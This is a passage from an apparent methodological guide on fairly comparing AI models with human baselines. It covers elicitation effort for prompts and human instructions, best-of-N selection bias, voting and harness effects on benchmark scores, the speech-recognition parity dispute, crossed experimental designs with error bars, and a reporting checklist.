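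Removing human attempts can also bias a comparison against the model by making people look better. METR estimates a task's length from the time successful people needed, and kept 286 successful attempts out of about 460. It left out failures partly because many seemed to have causes that don't apply to models, such as boredom or a payment scheme that rewarded giving up early. But METR acknowledges that this makes hard tasks look shorter than they are and so understates what the models can do. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a forum post by someone who wrote one of the tasks, points out that because attempts were mostly limited to eight hours, a task that takes people one to ten hours would get about the same estimate as one that takes one to a hundred.

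For accuracy scores like the company's, the same rule for excluding answers can apply to people and models. Before the final test, the company writes down its reasons for excluding answers, which can't depend on whether an answer is correct. People and models get the same chance to correct an unusable answer, and the company reports the scores with and without the excluded answers.

In the contract test, the web form asks a lawyer to try again if she leaves an answer blank, so if the script can't read the model's answer, it should ask the model once to resend it. If the second answer is also unreadable, it counts as wrong. The company shouldn't exclude the clause, because a model may run out of space on the hardest clauses, and excluding those would give it an easier test than the lawyers took. The company can drop a lawyer who fails, say, two of four attention checks. It can also rerun the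 model if a software fault cut off the text of a clause, just as it would let a lawyer start again if her web page had failed to load.

If the company discovers after the test that neither side had a ruling on some kind of clause, it should remove those clauses from both scores. It shouldn't add a ruling to the prompt and rerun the model unless it also recruits new lawyers and gives them the same ruling.

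## Balance the work spent on prompts, scaffolds and instructions

Rulings on unequal caps and late fees remove one source of error for both the lawyers and the model, but the engineer can still try other changes, such as asking the model to check its own answers or taking a vote over several of them. The lawyers' instructions usually stop changing once a pilot shows that people understand them. To balance the effort, the company has to improve the instructions in much the same way as the engineer improves the prompt, and use the same rule for when to stop.

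### How evaluators develop a model's performance

The AI Security Institute gives its researchers a checklist for elicitation experiments. Following it on the contract project, the engineer would first measure a baseline with the plain task explanation, to see later what each change added. She would run a pilot and fix glaring failures, such as answers that the script can't read. Then she would try the known prompting techniques until none of them helps any more, and build a scaffold if the task needs one. Under the checklist, researchers also report ideas that failed, so that colleagues don't repeat them.

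The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to record each change, the reason for it and its effect. The engineer's record might begin like this:

| Version | Change | Reason | Score on development clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full task explanation | Baseline | 71% |
| 2 | Ask for a final line with only "yes" or "no" | The script couldn't read 14 answers | 75% |
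| 3 | Ask for reasoning before the answer | The model missed shifts in long clauses | 79% |
| 4 | Tell the model it is a senior lawyer | A colleague's suggestion | 79%, so dropped |
| 5 | Take the majority of five answers | Answers changed from run to run | 81% |

Version 4 stays in the record because a reader who sees only the final prompt can't tell how many attempts came before it.

The Network also recommends dividing the items into three separate sets: two to five items for first experiments by hand, 70–80% for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. It calls these percentages a rule of thumb, because the number of items matters more than the share. If the company divided its 200 clauses this way, it might have only 50 left for the final test. A score of 70% on 50 clauses has a standard error of about 6.5 points, the typical distance between a measured score and the true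 accuracy. The company would do better to collect 300 more clauses for development and keep all 200 for the test. All the clauses from one supplier should go into the same set, since suppliers reuse their wording.

METR's 2024 guidelines, which separate spurious failures from real ones, include a stopping rule. Evaluators sort the failures on the development tasks by cause and work on the most important causes. They can stop when they have dealt with every major type of failure, or when they have dealt with the top five and new types keep appearing. They then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and ideally a second team later tries to do so. The guidelines also include some retraining, which goes beyond elicitation, but the stopping rule works without it.

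### The same steps for the lawyers

The engineer's colleague can develop the lawyers' instructions in the same stages. She starts with a baseline, in which five pilot lawyers judge 40 development clauses using the full task explanation. She then fixes gross failures, which for people are often problems with the form, such as a text box that cuts off the end of a long clause.

Next she tries different kinds of instructions, as the engineer tries different prompting techniques. One draft might be a page with a heading for each kind of clause. Another might lead the lawyer through a series of questions, such as whether the clause limits what someone owes and whether it limits both parties equally. A third might have fewer rules and more sample clauses. She gives each draft to a different group of five new lawyers, and all three groups work on the same 40 clauses. She keeps the best draft, writes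 two new versions, and tests all three on another 15 lawyers and 40 new clauses. After three rounds she has tried seven drafts on 45 lawyers, none of whom will take the final test.

A working procedure can serve as a scaffold for people too. The lawyers might go through a short checklist before they click, or mark doubtful clauses and return to them at the end. If the model gets to check its answers, the lawyers should have the same chance within the time allowed.

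Groups this small can't rank the drafts reliably by score. If individual lawyers' scores on 40 clauses have a standard deviation of 11 points, the average for five lawyers has a standard error of about 5 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 7. A draft that is actually 3 points better would often score lower. The colleague should therefore rely mainly on the reasons the lawyers give for their answers. If four of the five lawyers using one draft misapply the rule on mutual caps, and nobody using another draft does, that difference is more informative than the average scores.

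The noise could also end the work on the instructions too early if both sides stopped when the score no longer rose, because one group of lawyers might score low by chance. METR's rule suits both sides better because it depends on the kinds of error that remain. Before the work starts, the company can write down that each side will continue until it has tried to fix its five most common errors and the latest round has shown no new common error that different wording or a different procedure might fix. If the budget for the lawyers runs out before then, the company should report that their preparation was unfinished.

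### Four ways to count the effort

Suppose that on the contract project, the engineer and her colleague cost the company \$100 an hour, and a pilot lawyer costs \$150 for a one-hour session.

| Measure | Model | Lawyers | Who got more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 40 | 70 (25 for writing, 45 for pilot sessions) | Lawyers |
| Revisions | 60 prompts | 7 drafts | Model |
| Development clauses seen | 300 | 120 | Model |
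| Money | \$4,300, including \$300 to run the model | \$9,250 | Lawyers |

The company spent twice as much on the lawyers, but a critic could point out that the model's prompt went through almost nine times as many versions.

Each measure has a weakness. Money mostly reflects the price of a lawyer's time. Hours include the pilot lawyers' reading, which improves the instructions only if someone studies their answers. Revisions range from new procedures to punctuation changes, and the study of automatic scaffold-building described earlier found only a weak link between the number of rounds and the final score. The number of development clauses comes closest to measuring how much information about the task could have gone into each side's text, since every new clause can reveal a missing ruling. But it doesn't reflect that 15 lawyers judged each of their 120 clauses, which gives the colleague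 more evidence per clause. The company should report all four measures and whether each side met the stopping rule.

### Why the best of twenty prompts looks better than it is

Development items also prevent a bias that would arise even if the engineer's changes did nothing. Suppose she writes 20 prompts, and the model's true accuracy is 70% with each of them. She runs all 20 on the 200 test clauses and reports the highest score.

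Each measured score differs from 70% by luck, because the 200 clauses happen to suit some prompts better than others. The standard error of one score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{200}} \approx 0.032,$$

or about 3.2 points. Scores of this kind follow a bell curve closely enough for this purpose. The highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the middle. The best prompt will therefore score about 1.87 × 3.2 ≈ 6 points too high, so the engineer reports 76% for a model whose accuracy is 70%. If the lawyers are also right 70% of the time and the company reports their average, the model appears to beat them by 6 points.

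In practice the 20 scores aren't independent, because the same model reads the same clauses each time. If a clause's important words are easy to miss in a subclause, the model will get it wrong with most of the prompts. If the prompts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, half of the variance in each score is luck that all the prompts share, such as a test that happens to contain many easy clauses. That luck raises or lowers every score together, so it doesn't add to the bias from choosing the best prompt. The other half differs between prompts, with a standard deviation of 3.2 × √0.5 ≈ 2.3 points, so the best prompt looks 1.87 × 2.3 ≈ 4 points better than it is. With a correlation of 0.9, which is plausible for prompts that differ by a few words, the bias falls to about 2 points.

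The remedy is to choose the prompt on the development clauses and then run only that prompt on the test clauses. The winning prompt was probably lucky on the development clauses, so its score there is too high and the company shouldn't report it. That luck doesn't carry over to the test clauses, which played no part in the choice, so its expected score on them is 70%. But if the engineer sees the test score, rewrites the prompt and runs the test again, she is using the test clauses as development clauses, and the new score may be too high for the same reason.

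The same calculation applies to people. If twenty lawyers each had a true accuracy of 70% and their errors were independent, the top score on 200 clauses would be about 76%. A company that wants to compare the model with its best lawyers should choose those lawyers by their scores on development clauses, then use their scores on the test clauses.

### A better prompt against fixed human work

In the GDPval experiment described earlier, a revised prompt raised experts' preference for GPT-5's work by 5 points. That gain is slightly larger than the gap between GPT-5 and OpenAI's earlier o3 model in the win rates that Patwardhan and colleagues used to estimate costs. GPT-5 beat the professionals' work 39.0% of the time, and o3 did so 35.2% of the time.

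The prompt is mainly a list of compulsory checks. The model has to inspect its pages as images, write a program that searches for blank pages and overlapping text, and compare its files with the request. If a check finds a formatting problem, the model has to fix it and go through the whole list again. The prompt also contains facts about the people who will open the files, for example that links won't work where they read the model's message. Such facts belong in a specification that both sides get.

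The professionals' deliverables stayed the same throughout this experiment. The professionals had 14 years of experience on average and had to pass a training and a quiz to join the project. Each request and its deliverable went through about five human reviews, with revisions between them. But only GPT-5 benefited from the results of the comparison, since no one gave the professionals better instructions based on a study of the cases they lost.

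The new prompt addresses failures seen on GDPval, so part of the gain could come from fitting the prompt to those tasks. But most of its rules concern fonts and cut-off text, and would probably help with other office work.

The scaffold uses no test results when it chooses among four versions of each deliverable, so its choice isn't biased in the way the engineer's pick of the best score is. Matching it for people would be expensive, though. At an average of 404 minutes and \$361 in wages per task, four professionals would need about 27 hours and \$1,444 in total, and someone would still have to read all four versions.

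### Voting over 32 answers

*Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its first Gemini models, claims that Gemini Ultra beat human experts on MMLU with a score of 90.04%. The score is labelled "CoT@32", which means that the model reasoned through each question 32 times and a vote over the answers decided the final one. MMLU has 14,042 test questions, so this took about 450,000 worked answers.

The vote helps because a model often answers the same question differently across runs. If it is right 70% of the time on some contract clause, a majority of five independent answers is right 84% of the time, but if it is right only 30% of the time, the vote lowers this to 16%. Voting therefore helps when the model is right more than half the time on most of the questions where its answers vary.

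In Google's table, GPT-4 had the same 32 attempts and scored 87.29%. Most of the other models were compared less evenly, since their scores came from prompts with five worked examples and no voting. *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (2023), an outside evaluation, left out the voting because it "significantly increases cost" and may be impractical in many situations.

Asking one expert the same question 32 times would achieve little, because she would remember her answer. The nearest human equivalent to a majority vote over a model's answers is a vote among several experts, much like the human baseline for GLUE, which used the majority answer of five crowdworkers. A comparison should use voting on both sides or one answer from each. Gemini Ultra's lead over the experts shows only that a model with 32 attempts did better than people whose score included no such help.

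### Two harnesses, one model

A harness can make a larger difference than any of these prompts. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover how each game works and how to win. The score depends on how many actions the player needs to finish each level, compared with a human baseline.

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model on the same games. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets long. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presented the 99.9% as reaching the top of the benchmark.

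These two figures are each harness's best result from six settings for how much the model reasons. At the highest setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. With reasoning turned off, it scored 35.2% and 96.7%. Choosing the best setting mattered much more with the Standard harness, where scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, than with the Provider Adapter, where all six were within about 3 points of each other. The Provider Adapter runs were also cheaper at every setting.

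The change to the harness took little work by any of the four measures of effort. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described turning on the same two features for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize's original harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but ARC Prize's later measurements with Astra support its main point.

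The organisers of the ARC-AGI-3 human study deliberately gave testers less preparation than participants get in most studies. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people and models received the same prompt and the same list of actions. The organisers didn't mention ARC Prize or AI to the people, who had one attempt at each game and earned \$5 for each one they solved, on top of a fee of more than \$100. *VISTA* (2026), which summarises the study, adds that sessions lasted 90 minutes and that testers had to stop after 30 minutes on a game. They had no scratch pad.

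The developers, however, changed the games themselves to suit people. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize explains that ten people tried each game and that a game qualified only if at least two finished it. When fewer did, the developers watched replays to see where players got stuck and revised the game. These revisions are a kind of elicitation effort because they remove obstacles that stopped people, though they change the test instead of the instructions.

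It also affects the claim that people can solve 100% of the games. On one public game, only 2 of 14 players reached the end. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among players who completed it, so players who got stuck don't make the baseline easier to match. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. The games in Astra's test are harder, so the average tester probably did no better there, and Astra probably beat that tester with either harness. The harness determines whether Astra also matched the stricter baseline, the median player who finished.

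Letting the model keep its reasoning between moves seems fair to the human testers, because a person doesn't forget her plan after every move. ARC Prize justifies the Standard harness by saying that it treats all providers' models alike, which matters when ranking models. For comparisons with people, the Provider Adapter is probably closer to their conditions. Readers should compare scores only from the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness.

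A harness built for particular games may not help on others. ARC Prize hired researchers to develop harnesses using three public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another. A report that gave only the first score would credit the model with an ability that depended on a strategy the harness's developers had supplied.

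### More careful human work

Speech recognition is the best-documented case in which more effort on the human side changed the conclusion. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) compared Microsoft's software with professional transcribers on recorded telephone calls. It used the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken. On Switchboard, a set of calls between strangers, the software had an error rate of 5.8% and the transcribers 5.9%. On CallHome, a set of calls between friends and relatives, the rates were 11.0% and 11.3%.

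The transcribers worked for a commercial vendor that handled Microsoft's recordings every week. The researchers added the test calls to one week's work "without further comment". One person transcribed each recording and a second corrected it. Much more development went into the software, which combined several recognisers with individual error rates on Switchboard between 6.4% and 7.7%. The researchers had used development data to choose and weight these recognisers.

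Researchers at IBM doubted the human figures, organised their own, more careful measurement with the transcription company Appen, and described it in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017). Appen chose transcribers for the quality of their past work and taught them the conventions behind the official transcripts, such as how to write contractions and unfinished words. Three people each transcribed all the calls independently, taking 12 to 14 hours per hour of audio. A senior transcriber then checked each version.

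Appen's best transcriber had an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. IBM's own software, at 5.5% and 10.3%, was more accurate than Microsoft's transcribers but less accurate than Appen's best transcriber on both sets. Compared with that transcriber, Microsoft's software made about 60% more errors on CallHome, where it had appeared to be slightly ahead of people.

IBM's human baseline is also biased. Stolcke and Droppo (2017) point out in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* that IBM chose the transcriber with the lowest error rate on the test data. This is the same mistake as reporting the best of 20 prompts, except that it favours people and there were only three candidates. After the quality check, the three transcribers had average error rates of 5.3% on Switchboard and 7.4% on CallHome. The same person was best on both sets, before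 and after the check, so that person was probably more skilled and not just lucky. IBM's software still had a higher error rate than the average of the three, slightly on Switchboard and by about 3 percentage points on CallHome.

The quality check explains little of the improvement over Microsoft's figures. It lowered the error rates by about half a percentage point on average. Even the weakest of IBM's first drafts for CallHome had 8.7% errors, compared with the 11.3% that Microsoft measured after two people had worked on the transcripts. Stolcke and Droppo, who worked on Microsoft's system, suggest that access to the whole conversation helped IBM's transcribers on CallHome. Microsoft's transcribers, like the software, received each stretch of speech separately. Part of the difference therefore came from information rather than effort, and a balanced test would have given the software the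 whole conversation too.

Microsoft's human figures also benefited from special treatment. Stolcke and Droppo admit that they adjusted the format of the transcripts by trial and error to fit the scoring rules, which they call "cheating" in the transcribers' favour. Without these adjustments, the human error rate would presumably have been higher.

In August 2017, *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* reported an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard, equal to that of IBM's best transcriber. Stolcke and Droppo had already warned that human results could improve if more transcribers took part or could discuss their disagreements, and they asked "where to draw the line on human effort". That depends on the claim, so the vendor that did Microsoft's weekly transcription was a reasonable yardstick for deciding whether software could replace that vendor. To claim "human parity",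 the researchers needed to keep improving the transcribers' procedure until it met the same stopping rule as the software.

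## Measure how much the unequal effort changes the result

IBM's human baseline was much better than Microsoft's, but the two differed in too many ways to tell how much of the improvement came from better preparation. The contract company can measure the effect of preparation directly by testing both the lawyers and the model twice, once with little preparation and once with a lot.

### Four scores instead of two

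In this crossed design, minimal elicitation means only the first draft of the task explanation. Developed elicitation means whatever each side had when it met the stopping rule. The lawyers had the final instructions with worked examples and a checklist, and the model had the final prompt with the same examples and a request to check its answer.

The model can take the test under both conditions, but a lawyer who has already seen the clauses can't take it again as if they were new. So the company recruits one pool of lawyers and assigns them at random to two groups, one for each condition. If a session costs \$150, as in the pilots, a second group of 60 lawyers adds \$9,000.

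Suppose the scores, in percent, come out like this:

| | Minimal | Developed | Elicitation gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | H0 = 68 | H1 = 79 | 11 |
| Model | M0 = 71 | M1 = 83 | 12 |
| Model's lead | 3 | 4 | |

A typical paper would contain only M1 and H0, and would report that the model beat the lawyers by 15 points. The matched gap, in which both sides are well prepared, is M1 − H1, or 4 points. The remaining 11 points are the bias:

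$$\underbrace{M_1 - H_0}_{15} = \underbrace{(M_1 - H_1)}_{4} + \underbrace{(H_1 - H_0)}_{11}$$

The bias equals the human elicitation gain and doesn't depend on any model's score, so the company can measure it by testing only lawyers. The same bias applies to every model compared with that baseline. If a public ranking used 68% as its human score, it would overstate the lead of every well-prepared model by 11 points.

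If the people are the better prepared side, the published gap is H1 − M0 and the bias is the model's elicitation gain:

$$\underbrace{H_1 - M_0}_{8} = \underbrace{(H_1 - M_1)}_{-4} + \underbrace{(M_1 - M_0)}_{12}$$

The lawyers would appear to lead by 8 points, though the model leads by 4 when both are prepared. The first comparison in the dispute over nested sentences had the same imbalance.

Treating the formula's result as the bias assumes that the lawyers' developed instructions were about as close to their best as the model's prompt was to its best. If work on the instructions stopped early, H1 is too low, so the true bias is more than 11 points and the matched gap is less than 4. This interpretation also assumes that the company chose the final prompt and the final instructions on development clauses. Otherwise, M1 or H1 is too high, because the best of many attempts scores well partly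 by luck.

### How sure the company can be

Suppose each lawyer judges 20 of the 200 clauses, so that six lawyers in each group judge every clause. The lawyers' true accuracy varies, with a standard deviation of 12 points. A score on only 20 clauses also depends on luck, which adds a standard deviation of about 10 points for the first group and 9 for the second. The standard error of the first group's average is

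$$\sqrt{\frac{12^2 + 10.4^2}{60}} \approx 2.05$$

points. For the second group it is about 1.94, and for the model, which judges all 200 clauses, it is √(0.83 × 0.17 / 200), or about 2.66 points.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for the difference between two independent scores, which is to square the two standard errors, add them and take the root. Multiplying the result by 1.96 gives the 95% margin:

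| | Estimate | 95% margin | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published gap (M1 − H0) | 15 | about 6.5 | 8 to 22 |
| Matched gap (M1 − H1) | 4 | about 6.5 | −2 to 10 |
| Bias (H1 − H0) | 11 | about 6 | 5 to 17 |

The whole range for the published lead is above zero, but the range for the matched lead extends below zero, so the lawyers could be slightly better. The company has good evidence that preparation mattered but weak evidence that the model is more accurate than well-prepared lawyers.

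Recruiting more lawyers alone wouldn't solve this. Even if the company knew H1 exactly, the model's 200 clauses would leave a margin of error of about 5 points, which is more than the lead. An 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 4 points requires a standard error of about 1.4 points, which would take roughly 2,000 clauses and 170 lawyers in the developed group. Software such as *evalci* (2026) does this kind of calculation for comparisons between two models and lets the user specify how often the same items are hard for both.

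It takes less work to run the model several times on each clause and average its scores. Unlike voting, this doesn't raise the expected score. In an example from Miller, where question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, collecting four answers per question halves the variance of the model's score. The reduction for the contract clauses would depend on how consistent the model is from run to run.

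The most serious simplification in these margins is treating the clauses as independent. Suppose the 200 clauses come from 20 suppliers with ten each, and the model's results on clauses from the same supplier have a correlation of 0.1. The margin on the matched gap then grows from 6.5 to about 8 points. Miller found a much larger effect on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, where allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error.

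The calculation also ignores the overlap in items. If lawyers and the model find the same clauses hard, an unlucky set of clauses lowers both scores and the effect partly cancels in the difference, so the true margin of error is smaller. But the calculation treats each lawyer's 20 clauses as a fresh draw, although six lawyers in the group judged each clause, and this makes the true margin larger. The company can avoid both errors with a bootstrap, which means redrawing suppliers and lawyers at random from its data thousands of times and measuring how much the gap varies. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for simple tests, but this sample is complicated.

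### Curves of score against effort

Four scores show only the two ends of the preparation. The company could also test the intermediate versions, which might give these results:

| Hours spent after the first draft | Lawyers | Model | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 71% | Model, by 3 points |
| 10 | 75% | 73% | Lawyers, by 2 points |
| 20 | 76% | 78% | Model, by 2 points |
| 40 | 77% | 83% | Model, by 6 points |
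| 70 | 79% | 83% (work ended at 40 hours) | Model, by 4 points |

Early on, a few rulings fix most of the lawyers' mistakes while the engineer is still repairing the answer format, so the lawyers overtake the model. Later, the engineer's work on long clauses raises the model's score while the lawyers improve slowly. A researcher who stopped after ten hours on each side would report that the lawyers are better, and one who stopped after twenty hours on each side would report that the model is better. The typical published comparison takes the model's score from the 40-hour row and the lawyers' score from the top row.

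With 60 lawyers per group, differences of 2 points are well inside the margin of error, so the company couldn't claim that the ranking had really flipped. Each row also needs a new group of lawyers, and five groups would cost \$45,000. A practical version might have three human groups and a dozen points on the curve for the model. The company should report the whole curve, because choosing the row with the largest lead would exaggerate it. When *evalci* compares models, it guards against this by correcting for all the comparisons, including those the researcher doesn't report.

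The curve of human performance against elicitation effort can have an awkward shape. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, measured three points on such a curve by randomly assigning 307 online workers to different instructions for judging whether photographed building entrances were barrier-free for wheelchair users. Each worker judged the same 100 images.

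One set of instructions was a single sentence saying that wheelchair users must be able to get in without another person's help. Workers given this sentence were right 74.9% of the time. A second set added that entrances must have no steps, that a small doorstep was acceptable if technically necessary, and that ramps must be easy and safe to use. This raised accuracy only to 76.8%. The full rules limited doorsteps to 2 cm, told workers to ask themselves whether they saw a stair or a mere doorstep, and required a handrail on every ramp. These raised accuracy to 85.6%.

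The first improvement to the instructions added about 2 points and the second added 9. A team that planned to stop when the score levelled off might have done so after the first. The full rules probably helped so much because the researcher who made the answer key had followed them. A worker who saw only the single sentence had no reason to think that a gentle ramp without a handrail counts as a barrier.

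Better pay helped much less than clear rules. A £3 bonus for accurate work, on top of £4.50, raised average accuracy from 78.2% to 80.1%. Clear rules slowed workers from 2.56 to 2.95 seconds per image, so a comparison that gives both groups equal time must allow enough for the longer instructions.

### Studies that varied both sides

Few published studies have varied the preparation of both people and models. The closest ones change a single factor, such as the answer format or the amount of practice, and none of them keeps preparing both people and models until they stop improving.

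*Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (2023) had people and models answer comprehension questions either at any length or in one word. The models did better with one-word answers and people did not, which shrank the gap between them by about 36% on a log-odds scale. (Log-odds express a probability without squeezing differences near 0% and 100%.) People led in both formats, but a study that used only free-length answers would have exaggerated their lead. All the models date from 2023 or earlier.

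In *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models*, Tan, Prystawski and colleagues (2025) varied how much earlier material people and models saw, and in what order. In the original game, one player describes an abstract shape so that the others can pick it out of twelve. Over six rounds the players settle on short names for the shapes, which outsiders find harder to follow. The researchers showed the transcripts to 392 new people, in four groups with different orderings, and to four open models. Random guessing would be correct 8.3% of the time.

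People did fairly well from the first round, even when the transcripts came from a mixture of games, and practice helped them much less than it helped the models. Without earlier rounds, the models were barely better than chance, but with earlier rounds from the same game they quickly reached about 80%. One of the four models, Qwen 2.5 VL, did much worse in later rounds, perhaps because the transcripts became too long for it. These effort curves show that the human lead was far larger at the start than at the end.

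It is less clear that the models' improvement counts as elicitation. When the earlier rounds came from other games, the models' accuracy was only 30–50%, so most of the gain came from learning what one group called its shapes, which is part of the ability under test. The models also saw the correct answer to every earlier item, while people learned only whether they had been right. People who had got a shape wrong were right about half the time when it came up again. Telling them the answer might have raised their accuracy, but nobody has measured by how much.

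Other studies track how people and models improve with practice. In *How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?* (2025), eight students played 20 rounds of Twenty Questions, and all eight earned a higher total reward than Claude, the best model. *Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025) found that models got better at an artificial grammar with each block of examples, as people had in an earlier experiment, and that the same one of two grammars was easier for both. *TutorGym* (2025) found that AI agents and students had similar error rates as they practised with tutoring software. The researchers suspect that the examples mainly showed the agents where to enter answers and in what order. If so, the agents' improvement would be a good example of an elicitation gain. None of the three studies compares rough instructions with careful ones.

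The experiment with flawed instructions by Webson and colleagues, described earlier, came closer to the crossed design because it varied the instructions for both people and models. But its most developed instruction was an ordinary clear sentence, with no examples or revision for either group.

In their puzzle study, Wang and colleagues also gave both people and models an introductory puzzle intended to suggest a strategy. It hardly affected which correct answers either group chose, but this doesn't show whether such an aid would raise a score.

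### When nobody can retest the people

Often the people can't be retested because they are no longer available, the budget is spent, or the baseline comes from someone else's paper. H1 is then unknown, but a reader can still calculate how large the human gain would have to be to reverse the claim. This reversal threshold is the published gap. In the contract example, better preparation would have to raise the lawyers' score by 15 points to erase the model's lead. A gain of about 8 points would bring the lead within the margin of error.

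The next step is to look for measured human gains on similar tasks. The experiment by Laux and colleagues is a reasonable match, since it also involves a yes-or-no judgement under a policy that people can't guess. Clear rules raised accuracy by 10.7 points in that experiment. The same gain here would leave the model ahead by about 4 points, which is too little to distinguish from zero.

Percentage points may be the wrong unit for the gain, because people who start with lower scores have more room to improve. The rules removed 43% of the workers' errors, from 25.1% to 14.4%. If better instructions removed the same share of the lawyers' errors, their score would rise by 13.6 points to 81.6%, and the model's lead would be 1.4 points. The company should give both estimates and say that a claim of superiority depends on the lawyers gaining less than the online workers did. Lawyers know what liability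 is, so they might gain less, but they may have firmer habits that conflict with the company's policy.

One similar task isn't enough to set limits on the gain. In *In Search of Ambiguity*, Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease (2021) had crowdworkers look for items that the instructions left unclear, then added some of those items to the instructions as worked examples, and accuracy improved. The size of such gains surely depends on how unclear the first draft was. Even if the company can't repeat the original test, it could run a small experiment, giving both versions of the instructions to new lawyers on other clauses.

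Human scores can also change for reasons other than preparation. *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (2024) compared GPT-4 with crowdworkers on a labelling task. GPT-4 scored 83.6%, and the majority vote of workers who used the more advanced of two interfaces scored 44.2%. The researchers then excluded unreliable workers and combined the remaining labels with a method that estimates how reliable each worker is. This raised the same group's score by 37 points, to 81.5%, with no change to the workers' instructions. The 81.5% was the best of several combinations, so it is probably a little too high. Still, a reader who had only the 44.2% and took the gain from clearer rules as the most the human score could rise would have wrongly concluded that GPT-4 was far ahead.

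The threshold is most useful when it is very small or very large. Microsoft's speech software led its transcribers by only 0.3 points on calls between friends and relatives, and that lead disappeared when IBM measured people again. On the difficult medical cases mentioned at the beginning, o3 led generalist physicians by 60 points, and better preparation would have to eliminate three quarters of the physicians' errors to close that gap. That is far more than clear rules achieved for the online workers, so the model's lead would probably remain, though its measured size could be wrong by many points.

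A measured H1 is better evidence than a threshold. *Can you hear me now?* (2020) argues that researchers can be especially confident in a difference between people and machines if it remains when the test is sensitive enough to bring out what people can do.

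## Check a published comparison for unequal effort

Readers of a published comparison can often work out how the researchers prepared each side, though the human side tends to be harder to reconstruct. Cowley and colleagues looked at the human baselines behind well-known claims that models outperform people, and found that the articles often left out basic facts, such as the number of people tested, how the researchers recruited them, how much their scores varied, or the details of the task. The 2021 guidelines of NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, told authors to report the task they gave to human participants, so a recent article that omits it deserves some suspicion.

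### The procedure

1. Find the exact text that each side received. The prompt is often in an appendix or a code repository, and the people's instructions may appear only in a screenshot. If the authors print the whole prompt but describe the instructions in half a sentence, they probably worked harder on the prompt.
2. Find out who wrote each text and how often they revised it. Words such as "iteratively" or "best-performing" suggest several versions. The revisions may also have happened in an earlier paper by the same group.
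3. Check which items the authors used for the revisions, and whether any of them were test items.
4. Count the worked examples on each side, including practice items with feedback.
5. Check whether either side could ask questions, and who answered them.
6. List the people, answers and runs that the authors removed. If the data are public, recalculate the scores without the removals.
7. Decide whether the claim concerns ability or present use, since that determines how much preparation each side should have had.
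8. Compare the reversal threshold (the gain by the less prepared side that would erase the gap) with gains that researchers have measured on similar tasks.

If the performance gap is large or the claim is modest, a study's conclusion can hold even though one side got far more help, so an imbalance isn't a reason to dismiss the study.

### A reporting table

Authors could save readers most of this work by filling in one row for each comparison. The completed row below describes the contract company's final test, after it had developed both sides.

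| Study | Texts | Revisions | Worked examples | Questions | Removed | Claim | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What to enter* | Where to find both texts, and who wrote them | Versions tried and items used on each side | Number on each side | Whether each side could ask, and who replied | People, answers and reruns, with reasons | Ability or present use | Size, margin, and the gain that would erase it |
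| Contract clauses | Both in the appendix. Prompt by an engineer, instructions by her colleague | Model: 60 prompts, 300 clauses. Lawyers: 7 drafts, 120 clauses. No test clauses | 8 on each side, the same clauses | Neither side could ask | 2 of 62 lawyers, who failed attention checks. No model answers | Ability | Model by 4 points, margin 6.5. A further gain of 4 points by the lawyers would erase it |

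Authors who recorded hours and money can add them under "Revisions". Authors who fill in the row before the final test still have time to run a pilot if they have nothing to enter for the human side.

### GPT-4.5 and the Turing test

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a test of machine intelligence in which an interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran it with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 online workers. Participants played up to eight five-minute games, half as the interrogator and half as the human witness, who tries to convince the interrogator that they are human. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B in 56%. Guessing would give 50%.

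Both models had a long prompt telling them to play a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who doesn't try very hard to seem human. They were to leave out apostrophes and final full stops, keep most replies under five words, and sometimes use slang such as "ngl". Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five prompts and seven models on visitors to their website. The prompt also included recent news and chart songs, which only gave the models what people already knew. Other parts gave tactical advice, such as making an educated guess if the interrogator asked about the weather.

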